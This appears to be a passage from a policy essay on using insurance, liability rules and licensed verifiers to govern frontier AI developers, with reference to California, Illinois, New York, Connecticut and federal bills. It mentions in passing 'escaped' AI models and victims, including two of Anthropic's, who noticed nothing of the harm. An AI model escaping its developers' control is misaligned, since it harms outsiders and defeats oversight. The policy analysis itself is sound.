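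Members would also fight over ratings. Suppose the mutual's inspectors rate one developer poorly, raise its premium from $160 million to $240 million, and tell it to stop a training run until it improves its security. The developer might say that its competitors were using the mutual to slow it down, and outsiders couldn't tell whether that was true. If the law required insurance and nobody else sold it, the developer would sue, because losing cover would end its frontier work. A mutual would need arbitrators who were independent of every member and could see the confidential evidence. With a compulsory pool, a developer could typically appeal to the state insurance commissioner, who could check that the pool had followed its own pricing rules but probably couldn't judge whether the model was dangerous.

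### Why the liability rule matters

If victims have to prove that the developer was careless, its insurer may find it cheaper to win lawsuits than to prevent accidents.

For example, an insurer might cover a developer with a 2% chance each year of a $1 billion accident. Under strict liability, the insurer expects to pay $20 million a year. A safety measure that costs $6 million a year and halves the chance of an accident would cut that expected payout by $10 million, so the insurer would want the developer to adopt it.

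Under negligence, victims might win only half the time. The insurer would then expect to pay $10 million a year, and the same safety measure would save it $5 million, less than the measure costs. But if the insurer spent $2 million a year on lawyers and careful record-keeping, and this reduced the victims' chance of winning to 20%, its expected payouts would fall by $6 million without the accident becoming any less likely. The safety measure would then save the insurer only $2 million a year. The measure might also help the developer in court, which would narrow the gap, but the lawyers could still be the better investment.

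Courts often decide whether a company was negligent by comparing it with the rest of its industry. If an insurer covers every frontier developer and pays for research that reveals a better safeguard, any customer that hasn't adopted the safeguard becomes easier to sue. The insurer would therefore want every developer to meet the current standard, but might not want the standard to rise. Trout calls this the most severe way that regulation by insurance can fail, and adds that his own preference for a single insurer could make it worse. Strict liability would remove this disincentive to raise the standard.

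He would also make the developer the only company that victims can sue, as the law does for nuclear operators. This would protect insurers from lawsuits over their safety advice.

Trout points to workers' compensation as a success. In the 1910s American states made employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault, and insurers sent engineers into the factories. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, but machines and working conditions also changed over those years, so insurers weren't responsible for the whole drop. Injured workers also knew that they were hurt and who employed them, whereas the victims of an escaped model may notice nothing, as happened with two of Anthropic's victims.

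Strict liability gives developers more reason to hide such incidents, because they would almost certainly have to pay for any they admitted to. Trout and colleagues want insurers to encourage or require a structured report on the causes of an accident before they settle a major claim. Such reports would help insurers learn from the accidents they hear about, but not from those that developers conceal.

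### Verifiers that developers pay

The main alternative to using insurers as private inspectors is for the government to decide which outcomes it wants and license private companies, called independent verification organizations, to check whether developers achieve them. Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", in part with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary version in which certification would protect a developer from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models.

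Weil objects that the developer would choose and pay its verifier, and would look for a lenient one. Supporters answer that the government could revoke the license of any verifier that passed everyone. Weil replies that only officials with expertise could tell whether a verifier was too lenient, and that a government with such officials would have much less need for private verifiers.

That reply goes a little too far, because checking inspectors takes fewer experts than inspecting every developer. An agency could, for example, repeat one inspection in ten and compare the results. It would still need some people qualified to dispute a verifier's findings about a frontier model, but perhaps a dozen instead of a hundred.

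Supporters of verifiers often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which manufacturers pay to test their products and whose safety mark appears on billions of them. According to Weil, the lab earned its reputation in the decades after 1894, when it answered to fire insurers who lost money if it was wrong. Manufacturers can pay for the tests today because the people a toaster might burn are mostly its buyers, who therefore want an honest mark. The victims of an escaped AI model might never have bought anything from its developer, so the developer's customers may have less reason to insist on honest testing.

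Weil would have insurers do the verifying. The government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that the insurers could pay, which it already knows how to do. An insurer could hire the same experts a verifier would, or pay an independent firm to do the evaluation. The insurer would examine the developer again after a significant change, such as a new frontier training run. It would charge more when it couldn't understand a system, so a developer that wanted a lower premium would have a reason to show the insurer more.

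But the developer would choose and pay its insurer too, and Weil concedes that for the most extreme risks an insurer is no better than a paid auditor. For those risks, the possibility of losing a government license may be a stronger threat than a claim that will probably never come.

CSIS wants to combine insurance with licensed verifiers, who would supply the information that insurers lack. Its report received funding from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the verifier model. The combination makes sense because an underwriter could use a good technical report and would risk its own money by trusting a bad one.

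Insurers would have much less reason to inspect developers thoroughly if the certificate also protected developers from lawsuits. A bill in Ohio would presume that a developer isn't liable for harms its verifier has checked for, unless the victim has clear and convincing evidence of misconduct such as lying to the verifier. If this cut victims' chance of winning from 50% to 10%, the insurer's expected losses would fall by four-fifths, and any inspection would be worth four-fifths less to it. Trout and colleagues warn against replacing insurance with blanket immunity for certified companies, and Weil fears that developers would do only what earned them the protection.

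### Capture, lobbying and permission to proceed

A developers' mutual would belong to the companies it inspects. They would all like lower premiums, and might agree to ignore any danger that was expensive for all of them to fix. Trout answers that no single member would control the board. This helps against one reckless company, but not against a risk that every member wants to take. With only five members, the way votes are allocated also matters. If votes were proportional to premiums and one developer paid 60% of them, the mutual would be little better than that developer's captive insurer.

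Insurers might also try to reduce claims by lobbying to limit what their customers owe. Trout cites a study of the American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s, which found surprisingly little sign that insurers had much influence. He adds that courts in many places award more when they know a defendant is insured. But the study is only weak reassurance, because those insurers had customers in every industry, while a mutual would represent a few very rich companies that already lobby.

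Critics also worry that if private inspectors seem to be doing the job, the government will never hire its own qualified inspectors. Trout says this concern deserves its own paper. He notes that private rules sometimes lead to public ones, as when car insurers lobbied for mandatory airbags, and that the threat of government action can keep private inspectors strict. That threat depends on the government being able to act, and the government has no equivalent of the NRC for AI.

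A further objection is that insurance puts a price on a danger instead of forbidding it. A developer that had paid its $160 million could tell critics that independent experts had examined its work and allowed it to continue. Weil says the system is working if a company has to change direction because it can't afford the premium. But a company that can afford the premium may proceed, however dangerous its work is to people outside the contract.

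This problem is clearest in the compulsory pool, because states create such pools to make sure that customers can get cover. If the pool had to insure every developer that paid, outsiders could not tell from its policies which developers were safe. If it could refuse, a group of insurance companies would decide who may train frontier models, a power that legislatures normally give to a regulator. Trout's proposal leaves this choice open. As a compromise, the pool could insure any developer that met its published conditions, and a public agency could hear appeals.

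### What the law requires so far

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans, send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and protect whistleblowers. It doesn't require insurance or an outside audit. Most of these duties apply only to companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. An independent developer that sells nothing would be exempt from those duties, but would still have to report critical safety incidents. An insurer could start from the published plans and ask the developer to explain any differences between them and what its inspectors found.

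Illinois and New York go further and require outside audits of frontier developers. CSIS complains that neither state licenses the auditors or sets standards for their independence, so developers may pick friendly auditors. Connecticut will license up to five verifiers in a voluntary trial that starts in July 2027, and courts will give some weight to their findings. The Ohio bill was still in committee in August 2026. California's SB 813, which would have protected certified developers from lawsuits, failed this session, according to Weil.

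The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal officials. Weil argues that an amendment could add an insurance requirement, since the bill already provides for licensing and federal oversight.

California requires insurance for one kind of AI, self-driving cars. A company that tests them on public roads must show that it can pay $5 million in damages, and it may do so by insuring itself. This rule is much closer to the broad requirement that Trout criticizes than to the narrow one he favors.

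In 2024, when California was considering an earlier safety bill that the governor later vetoed, Anthropic asked legislators to rely less on enforcement before any harm and more on holding developers responsible afterwards. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported that by October 2026 the company was showing members of Congress a draft bill on AI safety and security. Under the leaked text, as described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026), evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered this weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft leaves out the main safeguard that supporters of verifiers rely on, which is the threat that an evaluator will lose its license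 for being too lenient.

The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Most claims against a developer would rest on state law, so if the new wording blocked some of them, insurers would have less to lose from an accident and less reason to inspect the developer beforehand.
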